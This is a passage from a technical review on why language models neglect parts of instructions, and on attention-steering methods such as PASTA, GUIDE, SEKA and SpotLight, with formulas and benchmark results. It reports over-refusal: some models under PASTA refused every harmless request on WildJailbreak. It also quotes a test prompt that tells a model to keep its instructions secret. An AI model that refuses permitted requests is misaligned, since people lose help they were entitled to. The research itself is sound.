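The averages are just as close. The forbidden word received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, while the negation received 0.006 in both. The model attends more to "Paris" than to "do not" whether or not it obeys. A word that names a thing may simply attract more attention than a negation.

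### What happens in the last layers

Rana instead locates the failure in the last few layers, and mainly in their *feed-forward networks*, the parts of a model that process each position separately. The model's internal state is a running sum, to which every attention layer and feed-forward network adds its output. The final score of a word therefore splits into separate contributions. Leaving out a final rescaling step,

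$$\text{score}(X) = w_X \cdot h_0 + \sum_{\ell} w_X \cdot a_\ell + \sum_{\ell} w_X \cdot f_\ell ,$$

where $h_0$ is the initial state, $a_\ell$ and $f_\ell$ are what attention and the feed-forward network add in layer $\ell$, and $w_X$ is the direction in the state that stands for the word $X$.

For prompts with a $P_0$ of at least 0.8, the last feed-forward network added 12.43 to the score of the forbidden word in failures and 9.66 in successes. Attention in the same layer lowered the score by 0.78 in failures and 1.18 in successes. The feed-forward network therefore added 2.77 more in failures, and attention subtracted 0.40 less. If the scores of other words stayed the same, a difference of 2.77 would make the forbidden word about 16 times as likely relative to them, since $e^{2.77} \approx 16$.

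But the last layer helps produce whatever word the model outputs next, so under almost any explanation we would expect it to contribute heavily to "Paris" when the model answers "Paris". The breakdown shows where the final increase for "Paris" comes from, but not why the model began to favor that word.

To get causal evidence, Rana used *activation patching*, copying values between runs as Senthil Kumar did. For 250 prompts, 50 from each row of the table above, Rana copied the state from the run without the ban into the run with it, one layer at a time. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than one percentage point. In the last two layers, it raised the probability by 24 to 38 points in cases where the ban had worked, which makes sense because the patch removes the ban's effect.

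In failures, the same patch, which removes the effect of the ban, lowered the forbidden word's probability by 11 to 15 points from layer 24 onwards. This suggests that the ban had raised the probability in these cases. Naming a word may therefore prime it in some failures, even though the attention pattern that was supposed to reveal priming doesn't show it. The first version's average of 5.2 points of suppression in failures doesn't rule this out, because most of its prompts were at one end of the pressure scale or the other, whereas this sample gives equal weight to every level.

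Patching the whole state can't separate attention from the feed-forward networks, because it replaces what both have contributed up to that layer. At the end of the network, it also does little more than replace one run's answer with the other's. The small effects in early layers are more informative, since they indicate that the outcome is still undecided at layer 17. The results are also sensitive to errors. In the first version, patches in the early layers lowered the probability by 10 to 22 points, apparently because the code reused a stored state that earlier patches had changed.

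### Heads that bring the forbidden word forward

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, assign a larger role to attention. They tested nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B, on prompts that named a topic, forbade a word and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest continuation, a pattern they call a rebound. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

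That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ban, because a word may be more likely if it appeared a moment ago than if it appeared a thousand tokens ago, even if nobody forbade it. The more relevant experiment switched off attention heads one at a time. About 27 per cent of the heads made the forbidden word more likely and 30 per cent made it less likely. Typically 15 to 20 heads, mostly in the middle layers, accounted for at least 80 per cent of the rebound.

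The two studies used different models, but their results are compatible. Switching off a head removes the effect of both its attention weights and its values. The experiment therefore shows that some heads help promote the word, but it doesn't show that they give the word more weight when the model fails. The weights can be the same whether the model fails or succeeds, and the difference can come from the values or from what later layers do with them.

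### When the signal for the task is weak

A prominent word in a prompt can determine the answer even when the prompt doesn't forbid it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, give the example of the Bluesmobile, the car in the film *The Blues Brothers*. A model asked who produces the car should say Dodge, but it sometimes gives the film's title, which is closely associated with the word "Bluesmobile".

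Yang and colleagues suspected that the model's internal signal for the task, "name the producer", was too weak to overcome the association. To find that signal, they took each attention head's output and applied the step that normally turns a model's final state into word scores. This gives a list of the words the output most resembles. One head in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave "cities" and similar words for "The capital city of Japan is", and "companies" for a question about the maker of a car.

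They call such heads *lexical task heads*, because their output names the task. A head qualifies if, in at least 10 per cent of the prompts of a given style, at least one of its ten highest-scoring words is on a list of terms for the task. The list for the producer task includes "company", "firm" and "manufacturers". The threshold is low, so the group may contain heads that match only occasionally. But on average 73 per cent of the heads for a task were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples of it ("Korea: Seoul; Japan:"). Other heads, called retrieval heads, produced the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

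Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the task heads and produced larger outputs from them. To test whether this mattered, Yang and colleagues averaged the task heads' outputs over many prompts and inserted the averages into a prompt that doesn't state a task, such as "Japan:". Averaging keeps the task, which the prompts share, and blurs the individual answers. This recovered 10 to 90 per cent of the model's normal performance, depending on the task. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

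They then took prompts the model had answered wrongly and inserted the averages from successful ones, multiplied by increasing factors. This repaired some of the failures, and more of the retrieval heads produced the right answer as the task signal grew. So a weak task signal seems to cause some of the errors, although the repair doesn't show that the wrong answer came from a free association, such as the film title, each time.

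The strength of the signal has to suit the task. In a programming test, a moderate boost to the heads for "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python 90 per cent of the time, though in the published example it wrote the Python as comments inside a JavaScript function. A stronger boost made it repeat the word "Python".

Yang and colleagues also found that one ambiguous example could strengthen the signal for a different task. North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from, and after "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea", the model completed "Bluesmobile" with "America". The task heads for naming a country became more active, and those for naming a producer became less active. Accuracy dropped more sharply in a second test, where the model had to pick the even number from a pair. It fell from 94 per cent to 0 when the examples fitted "pick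 the first number" equally well. This is harder to call a failure, because nothing in those prompts favoured the even number and the model had chosen another valid reading.

All of these experiments changed or measured the heads' outputs, so they don't show why a head's output is weak. The head may give little weight to the relevant tokens, or the values at those tokens may be small or point the wrong way. The tasks are also much simpler than the car wash question. "Capital" and "company" each name a whole task, but no single word does that for an errand whose main requirement the user never states.

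### Words that call up the wrong kind of answer

Sometimes a word in the instruction seems to trigger a habit learned in training, regardless of what the sentence means. In the workshop paper *Superfluous Instruction*, Suzuki, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested three older models trained on FLAN, a collection of standard tasks with fixed wordings. They added a phrase that shouldn't change anything, as in "Answer the following question without generating unrelated text". They then replaced "text" with nouns characteristic of particular FLAN tasks, such as "questions", "summaries" or "hypotheses".

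The largest model, FLAN-UL2, scored 53.1 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, without the added phrase. Its average was 48.8 per cent when the researchers replaced only the word "unrelated" with synonyms, and 33.3 per cent when they replaced "text" with the characteristic nouns. The smallest model lost only 1.3 points. The word "questions" lowered FLAN-UL2's average the most, by 35.1 points to 18.0 per cent. Guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, so the model must often have replied with something other than the four letters, which the exact-match scoring counts as wrong.

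This fits the explanation that the nouns trigger a form of answer. If a word usually appeared in training when the model had to write a question or a summary, it could lead the model to write one again, even after "without generating". A yes-or-no task about sport shows this habit more directly. FLAN-T5 XXL often replied with an option number such as "(II)" to prompts containing the word "plausible", which also appears in a FLAN task with numbered options. Adding the superfluous phrase made the model answer yes or no more often, and its score improved.

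Not every result fits. "Answers" is one of the most characteristic words in FLAN by the researchers' measure, but it hardly changed FLAN-UL2's scores. "Terms" was among the least characteristic, yet it lowered the MMLU score by 14.8 points. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that some of the supposedly harmless words were common in a later version of the training templates. These models may also handle "without" badly, since the FLAN templates contain only positive instructions. The models are much weaker than current assistants and were trained on unusually repetitive wordings, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about models in use today.

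### Why more attention can fix a failure that attention did not cause

These failures don't all have the same explanation, and researchers haven't shown for any of them that the model gave the wrong word too much attention. This matters when interpreting methods that try to correct a model by changing its attention. The methods that Guardieiro and colleagues compare all raise attention on the instruction. If the model then follows the instruction, that doesn't show that it gave the instruction too little attention before.

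A small calculation shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in a successful prompt, a head gives the task clause a weight of 0.2 and the value there has a length of 1, so the clause adds $0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$ to the head's output. In a failing prompt, the weight is still 0.2 but the value's length is 0.5, so the clause adds only 0.1. If an engineer raises the weight to 0.4, the contribution returns to $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$, and the model may answer correctly. The higher weight compensates for the weak value, even though the original weight was normal.

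The repair also reduces the weight shared by the rest of the prompt from 0.8 to 0.6, and the answer may have changed because of what those tokens lost. *Inherited Heads* (2026), a study of models that listen to recordings, measured where the extra attention came from when researchers steered a model towards one segment of a recording. With a logit bias of 2, about 82 per cent of it came from the other segments, as one would expect if the model was ignoring the wrong speakers. With a bias of 5, only 17 per cent did, while 42 per cent came from the text of the prompt and 41 per cent from the *attention sink*, a token that absorbs a lot of attention but usually contributes little. Steering accuracy had levelled off by then, so the same gain in attention on the target can involve quite different losses elsewhere.

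In other failures, the attention weights may well be part of the cause. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* describes a prompt where the user contradicts the system message and the model's attention concentrates on the user's words, especially in later layers. But this is only one failure, and the mistake over priming came from looking at failures without checking the successes. Some evidence also suggests that attention can differ between models that follow instructions well and those that follow them badly. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026), which covers models that control robots, compares attention to the distinctive words of an instruction before and after training. The change depended on the kind of training, and the paper warns against claiming that attention always looks the same in both kinds of model. It also notes that its comparisons don't test whether redirecting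 attention would improve behaviour.

To show that low attention caused a failure, researchers would need to find lower attention weights on the clause in failures than in successes on prompts of similar difficulty, then raise those weights only to the level found in the successes and see whether the failures disappeared. If the repair takes far more attention than the clause ever gets in a successful prompt, it is probably compensating for something else. Researchers could also run a control that takes the same amount of attention from the rest of the prompt without giving it to the clause. *Inherited Heads* proposes, but does not yet run, a version of this for its recordings that changes attention only on the sink.

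## Reweighting key words by a fixed amount: PASTA, GUIDE and their successors

Extra attention to key words can correct an answer whatever caused the error, so engineers can try it before they know the cause. In the simplest methods, a person marks the important words, and software increases the model's attention to them by a fixed amount while the model runs. This requires no further training or rewording of the prompt.

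The tenant might mark the request for a summary so that the model doesn't neglect it in favor of "in a friendly tone". A test of whether this works would need a goal, a secondary detail that distracts the model from it, and separate scores for the two. Most tests of these methods only measure how often the model follows the marked words.

### How PASTA shifts attention

The approach goes back to PASTA, short for Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach, which Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*. In selected attention heads, PASTA scales down the weight of every token outside the marked span, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again:

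$$A'_{ij} = \begin{cases} A_{ij}/C_i & \text{if } j \in \mathcal{G} \\ \alpha A_{ij}/C_i & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad C_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{G}} A_{ij} + \alpha \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{G}} A_{ij} .$$

$\mathcal{G}$ is the set of marked tokens, and $\alpha$ is normally 0.01. Suppose the marked span has an attention share of 0.10. The factor reduces the other 0.90 to 0.009, so the new share is

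$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.009} \approx 0.92 .$$

Attention on the rest of the text drops from 0.90 to about 0.08. Dividing the other weights by 100 is equivalent to adding $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ to the logits of the marked tokens.

A head that puts 92 per cent of its attention on an instruction can carry little information from the text the instruction refers to. When Zhang and colleagues steered every head of LLaMA-7B, an early open model, the model did worse on a formatting task than with no steering. They therefore select heads by steering one at a time on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks, ranking the heads by score on each task, and keeping only those near the top for every task. For LLaMA-7B, 53 heads ranked in the top 400 on each of four tasks.

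A developer has to do this only once per model, but it takes a lot of computing. For a model with 1,000 heads, four tasks of 1,000 examples each would require 4 million test runs.

### Obeying the format and losing the answer

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on LLaMA-7B and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In two of the four tasks, they marked an instruction, either to replace "he" and "she" with "they" in a biography or to give a person's occupation in JSON. In the other two, they marked a fact. One was the opening sentence of a biography, which mentions the occupation the model has to name. The other was an updated fact that contradicted an older one in the same prompt.

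LLaMA-7B's average score rose from 67.3 with a plain prompt to 95.5 with PASTA. The paper's headline gain of 22 points compares PASTA with a prompt containing three worked examples, which scored 73.5. For the 95.5 result, the researchers used examples from the test tasks to choose which attention heads to steer. When they left the test task out of the selection, the average was 85.9.

The JSON task comes closest to a test of misprioritisation, because the user wants to know the occupation and the format is a secondary detail. The table shows the percentage of answers that were valid JSON and the percentage that also gave the right occupation.

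| | LLaMA-7B, valid JSON | LLaMA-7B, right occupation | GPT-J, valid JSON | GPT-J, right occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0 | 54.9 | 28.8 | 25.1 |
| Three worked examples | 84.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 | 72.7 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on the other three tasks | 88.2 | 49.1 | 46.7 | 34.7 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on all four tasks | 96.6 | 85.1 | 91.5 | 18.6 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on this task only | 95.6 | 86.8 | 85.7 | 79.4 |

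With heads chosen on all four tasks, GPT-J wrote valid JSON about three times as often as before but gave the right occupation less often. Among its valid answers, the proportion with the right occupation fell from 87 to 20 per cent. The third row shows a milder version of the same problem in LLaMA-7B. In both cases PASTA caused misprioritisation, because it improved the model's formatting but made its answers less accurate.

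The marked instruction asked for both the occupation and the format, so marking the words of the goal did not protect the goal. This is probably because the occupation itself was in the biography, which was outside the marked span and lost attention. GPT-J did much better with attention heads chosen for this task alone, so the damage isn't inevitable. But choosing heads this way requires labelled examples of the task, and a developer who has them could get most of the same gain by putting three in the prompt.

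The problem also occurs in newer models. In a 2026 test on maths problems with a required format, Kang and Kim found that PASTA raised format accuracy from 79.2 to 99.2 per cent, while the share of correct solutions fell from 82.7 to 48.1 per cent.

Marking a fact worked better. GPT-J's accuracy at naming occupations from the biographies rose from 72.8 to 95.0 per cent, and the share of cases in which LLaMA-7B gave the updated fact a higher probability than the outdated one rose from 58.5 to 99.6 per cent. The models achieved the user's goal more often, but the competing text was a distracting career history or an outdated fact, not a secondary detail of the request. The marked sentence also contained the answer or a strong clue to it, so a user who can already identify that sentence has less need of the model.

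### GUIDE: a smaller boost without choosing heads

*Pay Attention to What Matters* (Silva, de Domenico and colleagues, 2024) introduced GUIDE, a method that removes the search for heads. The user tags the key text, and the software adds a fixed bias, $\Delta$, to those tokens' attention logits. The recommended $\Delta$ is 2 for instructions and 1 for facts. A $\Delta$ of 2 raises an attention share of 0.10 to about 0.45, roughly half of what PASTA would give it, which may be why GUIDE can work without choosing heads.

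In the main test, the prompt was "Summarize in French" followed by a text of up to several thousand tokens. Mistral-7B Instruct wrote its summary in French 29.4 per cent of the time with the plain prompt and 60.4 per cent with a $\Delta$ of 2. Writing the instruction in capitals or putting "Important:" in front of it made little difference. The same bias raised the rate for the smaller Gemma 2-2B from 43.4 to 59.8 per cent, but a bias of 5 reduced it to 0.2 per cent. A bias of 5 is close to the 4.6 that PASTA in effect adds, so this drop is consistent with the finding that such a strong boost works only in selected heads.

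These figures show that the models obeyed a marked instruction more often. But the main goal was a summary, with "in French" as a secondary detail, and the score measures only the language, so a French text that missed the point of the article would pass. Silva and colleagues checked quality separately by comparing French summaries written with and without GUIDE to a larger model's summary of the same text. With a $\Delta$ of 2, GUIDE's version was the closer match in 49 per cent of pairs, so the boost neither harmed nor improved the summaries by this measure. With a $\Delta$ of 5, GUIDE's version was closer in 38.5 per cent of pairs.

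They also propose a measure called *Influence* to help choose $\Delta$. An attention share describes a single layer, while Influence follows the effect of the marked text through the whole stack. Marked tokens start with a value of 1 and all others with 0. Each attention layer then updates the value for token $k$:

$$I_{\text{new}}(k) = \frac{\lVert E_k \rVert\, I(E_k) + \lVert U_k \rVert\, I(U_k)}{\lVert E_k \rVert + \lVert U_k \rVert} .$$

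$E_k$ is the token's vector before the layer, and $U_k$ is what attention adds to it. $I(U_k)$ is the average Influence of the tokens that $k$ attends to, weighted by attention. An older measure, attention rollout, weights $E_k$ and $U_k$ equally, although $E_k$ is typically about 100 times as long. Suppose an unmarked token gives 0.10 of its attention to the marked span in the first layer. The span's score would be half of that, 0.05, under attention rollout, but $0.10/101$, or about 0.001, under Influence.

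The researchers set $\Delta$ by calculating the Influence of the instruction in ordinary letters and in capitals, then taking the difference between the logarithms. Capitals are an odd standard, because they barely helped Mistral and lowered Gemma's score for French from 43.4 to 40.8 per cent.

Influence was better than raw attention at predicting whether Mistral would write in French. A randomly chosen success had higher Influence than a randomly chosen failure 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for raw attention. But on a JSON task, the two measures did about equally well. Text length may also explain part of the French result. The instruction came at the start, so a longer text lowers its Influence, and models tend to follow instructions less well in long prompts.

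Because the effect of a fixed bias depends on the span's starting share, Venkateswaran and Contractor set a target for the share instead.

### Amplifying a phrase's effect on the output

Selective Prompt Anchoring (SPA) leaves attention alone and changes the model's final scores for the next token. Tian and Zhang (2024), in *Selective Prompt Anchoring for Code Generation*, designed it after finding that five coding models gave the user's prompt a smaller share of attention as their programs grew longer. At each step the model runs twice, once with the full prompt and once with blank tokens in place of the marked text. The difference between the two sets of scores is an estimate of what the marked text contributes, and SPA enlarges it:

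$$F(\omega) = f_{\text{masked}} + \omega\,\big(f_{\text{full}} - f_{\text{masked}}\big) .$$

With $\omega = 1$ the output is unchanged. The formula assumes that the effect of the text grows linearly with $\omega$, which is only approximately true. In practice, performance improves up to a point and then declines as $\omega$ increases. A value of 1.25 worked reasonably well for all six models tested.

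Suppose a user asks for a program that counts uppercase vowels and marks "uppercase vowels". The model is about to write the list of letters to count. With the full prompt, "aeiou" scores 3.2 and "AEIOU" 3.0, so the model would choose the wrong list. With the phrase masked, the scores are 3.4 and 2.0. With $\omega = 1.25$, they become

$$3.4 + 1.25\,(3.2 - 3.4) = 3.15 \quad \text{and} \quad 2.0 + 1.25\,(3.0 - 2.0) = 3.25 ,$$

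and the model writes the capitals.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python tasks, SPA raised the share of correct programs by DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B from 75.6 to 88.5 per cent. The 33-billion-parameter version of that model scored 81.7 per cent without SPA. On two harder benchmarks, the average gains were below 2 points. The main results also overstate SPA's benefit, because SPA ran only when the model's first program had failed a test, which gave the model a second attempt. When SPA ran without test cases to trigger it, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points, compared with about 7 in the main results.

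These gains are better evidence of progress towards the primary goal than GUIDE's, because the score depends on whether the program does what the user asked. But according to Tian and Zhang, the goal was competing with the code that the model had already written, rather than with a secondary detail. In the vowel example, "uppercase" is part of the goal, since a program that ignored it would count the wrong letters.

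### Editing keys before attention is calculated

PASTA has to read and change the full table of attention weights. Faster software such as FlashAttention never stores that table, so a developer who uses PASTA loses that speed. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, avoid this problem with Spectral Editing Key Amplification (SEKA), which changes the key vectors of the marked tokens before the model compares them with any query.

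To find out what to change, they give a model the same passage with a relevant question, with an irrelevant question and with no question. In some heads, the keys of the answer words shift in a consistent direction when the question is relevant. From these examples, SEKA calculates a matrix $P$ that picks out the part of a key lying along such directions. It then adds a multiple of that part to the key:

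$$k' = k + g\,P k .$$

The standard version of SEKA combines two such matrices, but the principle is the same. Suppose a key is $(2, 1)$, $P$ keeps the first entry, and $g = 0.5$. The new key is $(3, 1)$. Ignoring the usual scaling, its score with the query $(1, 1)$ rises from 3 to 4, while its score with the query $(0, 1)$ stays at 1. GUIDE would raise both scores by the same amount. SEKA's boost depends on the query, so a marked word gains attention mainly where its relevance directions align with the current token's query.

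SEKA edits only the heads in which the keys shift by more than a set amount. Applying random directions in unselected heads lowered Qwen3-4B's stricter pronoun score from 90.5 to 37.0. A variant, AdaSEKA, mixes several matrices, each based on a different kind of task, to suit the prompt.

In *PRISM-Δ*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026) refined the method by removing directions that relevant and irrelevant questions share, and by giving weaker heads a smaller boost instead of leaving them out. The table shows results, as percentages, for two models on three of PASTA's tasks.

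| | Qwen3-14B, updated fact | Qwen3-14B, occupation | Qwen3-14B, pronouns | Gemma3-4B, updated fact | Gemma3-4B, occupation | Gemma3-4B, pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 37.6 | 85.2 | 98.4 | 55.0 | 89.9 | 41.3 |
| Asterisks around the key text | 45.5 | 90.9 | 98.9 | 57.6 | 91.0 | 38.9 |
| PASTA | 76.8 | 88.5 | 91.0 | 78.4 | 82.6 | 67.4 |
| SPA | 84.2 | 57.9 | 91.6 | 93.9 | 48.0 | 76.1 |
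| SEKA | 98.9 | 90.3 | 98.7 | 98.0 | 92.4 | 81.5 |
| AdaSEKA | 99.0 | 91.2 | 99.9 | 98.7 | 92.9 | 93.8 |
| PRISM-Δ | 99.0 | 91.7 | 99.7 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 89.1 |

The methods that edit keys did best overall and differed little from one another on most tasks. SPA was much less reliable outside programming and badly lowered accuracy on the occupation task. Asterisks did better than PASTA on two of the three tasks with Qwen3-14B. In 2023, asterisks cut LLaMA-7B's rate of valid JSON from 60.0 to 18.6 per cent, so some newer models seem to respond better to ordinary emphasis.

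SEKA also adds much less running time than PASTA. On Qwen3-8B, it added 0.03 seconds to a 0.55-second run, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds. But SEKA made the text more repetitive. On the occupation task, Qwen3-4B's fluency score, which measures variety in short word sequences, fell from 4.64 to 3.68 with SEKA and to 4.13 with PRISM-Δ.

Ge and colleagues also tried editing the values of the marked tokens. Editing only the values raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on occupations from 79.8 to 82.4 per cent without harming fluency, while editing only the keys raised it to 92.4 per cent. So strengthening what a token contributes can help even when its attention weight in that head stays the same.

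The strength of the boost still needs tuning for each task and model. For Gemma3-12B on pronouns, PRISM-Δ worked best with a negative strength, which weakens the part of the key that the method is meant to strengthen. This makes it doubtful that the directions in $P$ simply represent relevance in every model.

None of the results in the table shows that reweighting made a model return to the main goal after it had followed a secondary detail instead. The studies of SEKA and PRISM-Δ left out PASTA's JSON task, the only one of the original four that scores the format and the answer separately. The pronoun task could have tested something similar, because its prompt also asks for the person's occupation, but its scores mostly measure the pronouns and the wording of the text. Li, Niu and colleagues had to revise the scoring because the original could reward an empty answer.

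### Who chooses the key words

All these methods require access to a model's internals. PASTA and GUIDE change attention weights or scores, SEKA changes keys, and SPA needs the scores for possible next tokens and a way to blank out part of the prompt. A developer running an open model has this access, but someone typing into ChatGPT or Claude doesn't unless the company provides a tool for it.

Someone also has to choose the words, and people don't necessarily choose the ones that help the model most. Tian and Zhang used an existing set of programming tasks in which programmers had marked the words they considered critical. Amplifying those words improved HumanEval scores by an average of 3.7 points, while amplifying the whole task description improved them by 5.5. Also amplifying the prompt's code and test cases reduced the gain to 4.8. They suggest that a model needs different words at different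 steps, so amplifying a narrow selection can distract it at some of them.

The model can also choose which sentences to emphasise. In *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024), a model first identifies the key sentences in a text, and the software then steers attention towards them. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gave exactly the right answer to 42.6 per cent of questions with an ordinary prompt and 58.1 per cent with this method. Repeating the chosen sentences in the prompt without steering did not help. But steering attention towards the entire text raised the score to 54.9 per cent, so about four fifths of the gain did not depend on choosing sentences.

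Marking everything can also hurt performance. Models often miss an answer in the middle of a long prompt. Li, Niu and colleagues gave models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and found that marking the middle passages made the models better at finding an answer there. Marking all 30 sometimes made this problem slightly worse, so the user needs at least a rough idea of where the answer is.

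Letting the model choose the key words makes sense if it can recognise what matters but fails to use it, as GLM-5.1 did when it pointed out that a plan was impossible and then calculated the cost. It is riskier when the model has misjudged what matters. A model asked to mark the key words of the car wash question might choose "50 meters away", and steering would then reinforce the mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this. The user could mark "I want to wash my car" instead, but would have to suspect already that the model might overlook it.

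A developer could have the software mark the same kind of text in every prompt, such as the sentence that states the task. This would suit the tenant, but it could make the model more likely to exceed the landlord's 200-word limit.

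## Keeping attention above a minimum: SpotLight

SpotLight replaces the fixed bias with an adjustable one. The user marks some text and sets a target for its share of the model's attention. SpotLight adds a bias only where the share is below the target, and the bias grows with the shortfall. IBM researchers Venkateswaran and Contractor released the method in 2025 and published it in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference.

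### How the bias depends on the shortfall

For each token, the model first calculates its attention weights as usual, and SpotLight compares the marked span's share, $\psi$, with the target. If the share is too low, every token in the span gets the same logit bias,

$$B = \log\frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi},$$

and the model runs the softmax again with the new scores. If the share already meets the target, nothing changes. SpotLight repeats this check in every head of every layer, so the same clause can get a large bias in one head and none in another.

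Suppose the span has a share of 0.04 and the target is 0.10. The bias is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$, which multiplies the span's part of the softmax by 2.5, from 0.04 to 0.10. The rest of the text still contributes 0.96, so the total is now 1.06. The softmax divides everything by this total, and the new share is $0.10/1.06 \approx 0.094$. In general,

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1 + \psi_{\text{target}} - \psi}, \qquad \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{1+\psi_{\text{target}}} \le \psi_{\text{new}} \le \psi_{\text{target}} .$$

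The new share falls short of the target because the bias doesn't account for the growth in the total. With a target of 0.10, the bounds on the right put the new share between 0.091 and 0.10. A bias of 0.98 would have reached 0.10 exactly. The difference hardly matters at such a low target, but it matters more at high ones. From the same starting share, a target of 0.8 gives a share of only 0.45.

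A low target takes little attention from the rest of the prompt. With a target of 0.10, unmarked tokens keep at least 91 per cent of their weight in each head. By comparison, when the marked span starts with a 0.10 share of attention, unmarked tokens keep about 61 per cent of their weight under GUIDE's recommended bias for instructions and about 9 per cent under PASTA.

SpotLight also makes the length of the prompt matter less. In the 2,000-token prompt where "in a friendly tone" started with a 0.002 share of attention, SpotLight would add a bias of $\log 50 \approx 3.9$ and raise the share to 0.091.

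### Better compliance with marked instructions

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight with a target of 0.1 on seven models from 2023 or 2024, ranging from 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared it with the plain prompt and with PASTA, which they applied to 75 selected heads.

IFEval prompts often mix the task and the instructions, so the researchers had another model rewrite each prompt to state the task first and then list the instructions. In one prompt, the task is to say what the word "jock" means to the model, and the list requires a response in two parts separated by three asterisks and forbids the word "jock". The researchers marked only the list.

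They also used 1,000 multi-hop questions from HotpotQA. Each came with ten paragraphs, two of which contained the relevant facts, and the researchers marked those facts. The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts for which the model followed every instruction and the percentage of HotpotQA answers that exactly matched the expected answer.

| | IFEval, plain | IFEval, PASTA | IFEval, SpotLight | HotpotQA, plain | HotpotQA, PASTA | HotpotQA, SpotLight |
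|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 42 | 53 | 43 | 44 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 32 | 40 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 44 | 51 | 54 | 54 | 59 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41 | 42 | 48 | 48 | 51 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 54 | 59 | 62 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 52 | 55 | 61 | 63 | 63 |

SpotLight improved every model on both tests. On IFEval, the average gain over the plain prompt was 7.7 points, compared with less than 1 point for PASTA. But most of the marked instructions were secondary details, and IFEval doesn't check whether the model did the main task. For example, a reply about the weather would pass the "jock" prompt if it had two parts and the right asterisks.

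An example in the paper shows how this can go wrong. The instructions tell Qwen2.5 7B to write one sentence, use the word "blue", refuse questions about stock investments and keep the instructions secret. The user asks which cryptocurrency is popular. Without SpotLight, the model recommends "blue chip" cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin. With SpotLight, it describes a blue sky over a tranquil lake. Venkateswaran and Contractor call this reply fully compliant, and it does follow every rule. But a one-sentence refusal to advise on investments, "blue chip or otherwise", would also have followed every rule, and it would at least have responded to the user.

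The HotpotQA results are more informative about the primary goal, because the score depends on the right answer. The average gain was 4.3 points. However, as in PASTA's tests with marked facts, the competing text was not a secondary detail of the request.

### Long conversations, complex tasks and refusals

A minimum share of attention should be especially useful in long conversations, where every new message draws attention away from the instructions at the start. To test this, Venkateswaran and Contractor built 300 conversations in which the same five instructions applied to all five of the user's requests. Over the conversation, accuracy on the instructions fell by an average of 18.2 per cent with the plain prompt and 9.3 per cent with SpotLight. The largest improvement they report was for Granite 3.1 8B, where the drop shrank from 22.1 to 6.3 per cent.

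Users without access to the model's internals can get some of this benefit by repeating the instructions at every turn. In a test on two of the models, this cut the loss from about 20 to 5 per cent. Venkateswaran and Contractor report that SpotLight gave higher accuracy than repetition, and that combining the two improved accuracy further.

ComplexBench is a better check on the primary goal than IFEval, because it also penalises answers that get the task wrong. SpotLight helped most with structural constraints, such as templates and punctuation. It also helped with topic and style, but not with broader qualities such as helpfulness. These scores make a large loss of task accuracy unlikely, but they don't rule out a small one, because the overall score could still rise if SpotLight fixed the format of ten answers and sent three others off topic.

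The refusal tests measure two competing aims separately. The researchers gave the models a list of forbidden topics, told them to reply "I cannot answer" to questions on those topics and to answer everything else, and marked these instructions. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful and harmless requests, SpotLight raised the rate of exact refusals by an average of 9.7 per cent. The harmless requests were designed to sound dangerous, such as asking how to "kidnap the audience's attention" in a speech. On average, the models answered slightly more of these with SpotLight, although Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B answered fewer. Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused all the harmless requests when used with PASTA.

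### The effect of the target and the choice of heads

Venkateswaran and Contractor also varied the target on Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.1 8B. IFEval scores remained fairly stable as the target rose. On WildJailbreak, higher targets made the models refuse more harmful requests but also answer noticeably fewer harmless ones, so a developer has to consider both effects when choosing the target.

They compared SpotLight with a version that rescales the attention weights directly, which did much worse at high targets. They argue that direct rescaling changes attention abruptly, while a logit bias works with the softmax. But the two operations are equivalent as long as the weights add up to 1 afterwards. A simpler explanation is that direct rescaling reaches its target and SpotLight falls short. At a target of 0.8, direct rescaling would leave only 0.2 of the attention for the rest of the text,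 while SpotLight would leave 0.55 in the earlier example.

PASTA needs a careful choice of heads, but SpotLight worked best when the researchers applied it to all of them. Steering a single head in one layer, or every head in one layer, often lowered the IFEval score below that of the plain prompt. Steering one head in each layer beat the plain prompt, and steering every head in every layer did better still. The researchers take this as a sign that information about the instructions is spread throughout the model. The small size of the attention boost probably helps too, because it leaves most of each head's usual behavior unchanged.

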